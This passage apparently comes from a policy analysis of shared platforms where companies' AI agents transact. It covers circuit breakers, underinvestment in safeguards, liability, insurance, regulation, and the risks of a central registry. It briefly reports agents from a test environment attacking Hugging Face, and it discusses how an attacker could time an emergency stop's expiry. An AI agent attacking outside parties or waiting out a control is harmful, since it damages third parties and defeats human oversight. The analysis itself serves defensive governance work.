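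A breaker can't undo an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their model, no policy for monitoring and intervening while agents run changes the probability that an irreversible disaster eventually occurs. The proof assumes that intervention can't change how often such disasters begin. This is plausible for a data leak that is over in a second, but less so for a long series of payments, where stopping after the first few could prevent the disaster.

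### Why each company spends too little

Even if these controls would benefit every member, nobody may pay for them. The argument has four premises:

1. A company that installs a safeguard pays the full cost.
2. The safeguard also protects other companies, because a compromised agent can compromise theirs.
3. The company gets no payment for this benefit to others.
4. Each company spends on prevention only while its own benefit exceeds the cost.

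So the companies spend less on safeguards than would be best for them as a group. Suppose a safeguard costs $60,000 and reduces expected losses by $40,000 for the company that buys it and by $10,000 for each of nine others. The group's expected losses would fall by $130,000, but the buyer would spend $20,000 more than it could expect to save.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for an equilibrium, a situation in which no company can do better by changing its own spending alone. They find that each company's shortfall is proportional to how much it endangers its neighbours. A simpler model than theirs shows why. Let *x* be the amount of prevention, *ax* the company's own benefit, *bx* the benefit to others and *kx*<sup>2</sup>/2 the cost. The company stops where its own benefit from a little more prevention, *a*, equals the extra cost, *kx*. The group would want it to continue until *a*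 + *b* equals *kx*. This gives

x<sub>company</sub> = a/k, x<sub>group</sub> = (a + b)/k

The shortfall is *b/k*, so it doubles when the benefit to others doubles. A model gateway with thousands of customers could therefore spend more on security than any of them and still have the largest shortfall.

Nagaraj and Lee use "prevention" to mean removing a dangerous ability or cutting a shared dependency, not better monitoring. In their model, a mandatory minimum level of prevention closes the gap. Their numbers are illustrative, so the theorem supports having a minimum but doesn't show how high a regulator should set it. The argument also doesn't apply where companies' agents can't affect each other.

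### Liability, insurance and competition

Liability would change the third premise. If the company had to compensate the other nine for the harm its agent caused, it would buy the safeguard, because doing so would save it $130,000. This works only if victims can identify the company and prove what its agent did, and if the company can afford to pay. A registry and joined logs would make such claims practical in a marketplace. The claims would still fail where many agents' reasonable actions combined to cause the harm, because no one contributor would be clearly at fault.

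Insurance would help companies pay damages, and an insurer could charge less to companies that install the safeguard. But the price of a policy that covers only a company's own losses would reflect the $40,000 and not the other $90,000. The price of liability insurance would reflect more of the harm to others, but only as far as the company was legally responsible for it. Insurance therefore passes on the incentive that liability creates and adds little of its own. Insurers would also need data on how reliable agents are, and Chan and colleagues suggest using records of how often people reject an agent's proposed actions. Nagaraj and Lee leave insurance pricing out of their model, so their theorem doesn't show that such pricing would fail.

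Competition between platforms is most promising as a way to reduce harm among members. A marketplace could buy the $60,000 safeguard itself and charge each of the ten companies $6,000, leaving all of them better off. It would have reason to do so if safety attracted members. Chan and colleagues hope that certificates will similarly lead developers to compete on safety, but the TRUSTe case shows that this can fail when customers can't check quality. A platform also has little commercial reason to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not a customer of the test environment from which OpenAI's agents attacked it.

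Member companies could also agree to rules that bind them all. Voluntary restraint is fragile because a company that limits its agents' use of a shared resource loses out to companies that don't. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share resources such as a fishery, the models usually exhausted the resource even though they could have sustained it. But Reid and colleagues also cite older research on human communities that preserved shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rose with each offence. A group of companies could adopt similar rules without waiting for a government, provided it could exclude members that broke them.

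### What current guidance and law require

A mandatory minimum needs an authority that can impose it, but most current documents on agents are only advisory. Reid and colleagues list several as reputable guidance for organisations that govern agents, including *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance; Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*; and the top-ten list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The table adds NIST's concept paper and the EU AI Act.

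| Document | Date | Use for a shared platform | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | 2026 | Advice to organisations that adopt agents | Nobody |
| Singapore's framework | January 2026 | Supports managing agents' identities, tracing data between agents and mapping data flows between organisations | Nobody |
| OWASP's list | Edition for 2026 | Supports checking authority before each sensitive action, and warns of attacks that exploit different meanings of the same term | Nobody |
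| NIST's concept paper | February 2026 | Describes a possible project on agent identity and authorisation | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, and for providers and professional users of AI systems | The companies it covers |

Reid and colleagues present the first three as guidance on single agents, so a company could follow all of them and still be unable to combine its logs with a supplier's. A marketplace can make voluntary guidance binding on its members by writing it into their membership contract. Private standards work similarly. For example, AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires companies to log their agents' actions, but only if they adopt the standard.

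The EU AI Act fits shared platforms awkwardly because it has no separate category for a marketplace where other companies' agents meet. The marketplace's operator has duties under the Act if it also provides or uses an AI system, such as an agent that ranks sellers. The duties on model providers concern the underlying models and don't settle who may suspend a seller's agent or who must pay for a failed order. Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and Chan and colleagues suggest that agent identifiers could help providers meet this duty. But the duty protects people, and both negotiators in the server purchase are agents.

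### The case against a gatekeeper

A marketplace that runs the registry, admissions, the circuit breaker and dispute resolution can decide who does business there. It could reject a competitor's agent on safety grounds, raise its fees once members depend on it, or favour its own purchasing agent. Reid and colleagues treat a platform that introduces its own agents as another participant, and leave market failures outside their scope. That misses a serious conflict of interest, since the platform, unlike ordinary participants, can suspend its rivals and read everyone's logs.

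A supplier with five years of good reviews could lose business by leaving such a marketplace, because it would have to start again with no reviews unless it could transfer its record. Reid and colleagues warn that a good reputation attracts more business, which further strengthens the reputation, regardless of the quality of the service.

Central control also creates a single point of failure. If agents must consult the registry before every purchase, an outage stops all trade. An attacker who takes over the registry could impersonate any member. Nagaraj and Lee calculate when a shared system becomes a better target than one isolated company. In simplified notation, this happens when the number of members exceeds

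K* = (C<sub>shared</sub> + P − C<sub>single</sub> + V)/M

Here C<sub>shared</sub> and C<sub>single</sub> are the costs of attacking the shared system and the isolated company, P is the expected penalty for attacking something so prominent, V is what the attacker gains from hitting the isolated company, and M is what the attacker gains per member from hitting the shared system. Suppose attacking the marketplace costs $400,000 with an expected penalty of $200,000, and attacking the isolated company costs $20,000 and is worth $50,000. If each marketplace member is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the marketplace is the better target once it has more than 63 members. If better security doubled the cost of attacking the marketplace, that threshold would rise only to 103.

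The formula assumes that the attacker's gain grows with every member while the cost of the attack stays the same. A marketplace can make that assumption less true by storing members' credentials separately, so that one break-in doesn't expose them all.

A shared platform could give up some of its functions. Several registries could accept identities issued by the others, an independent body could hear appeals, and members could have the right to export their records. This would slow coordination. For example, an agent expelled from one registry might keep trading through another that had not yet received notice of the expulsion.

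The power to order an emergency stop is harder to divide, because five operators that have to agree may act too late. The marketplace could keep that power, with each stop expiring after an hour unless an independent body extended it. This would limit abuse, but the independent body would have to be available at night, and an attacker who knew the rule might wait for the stop to expire.
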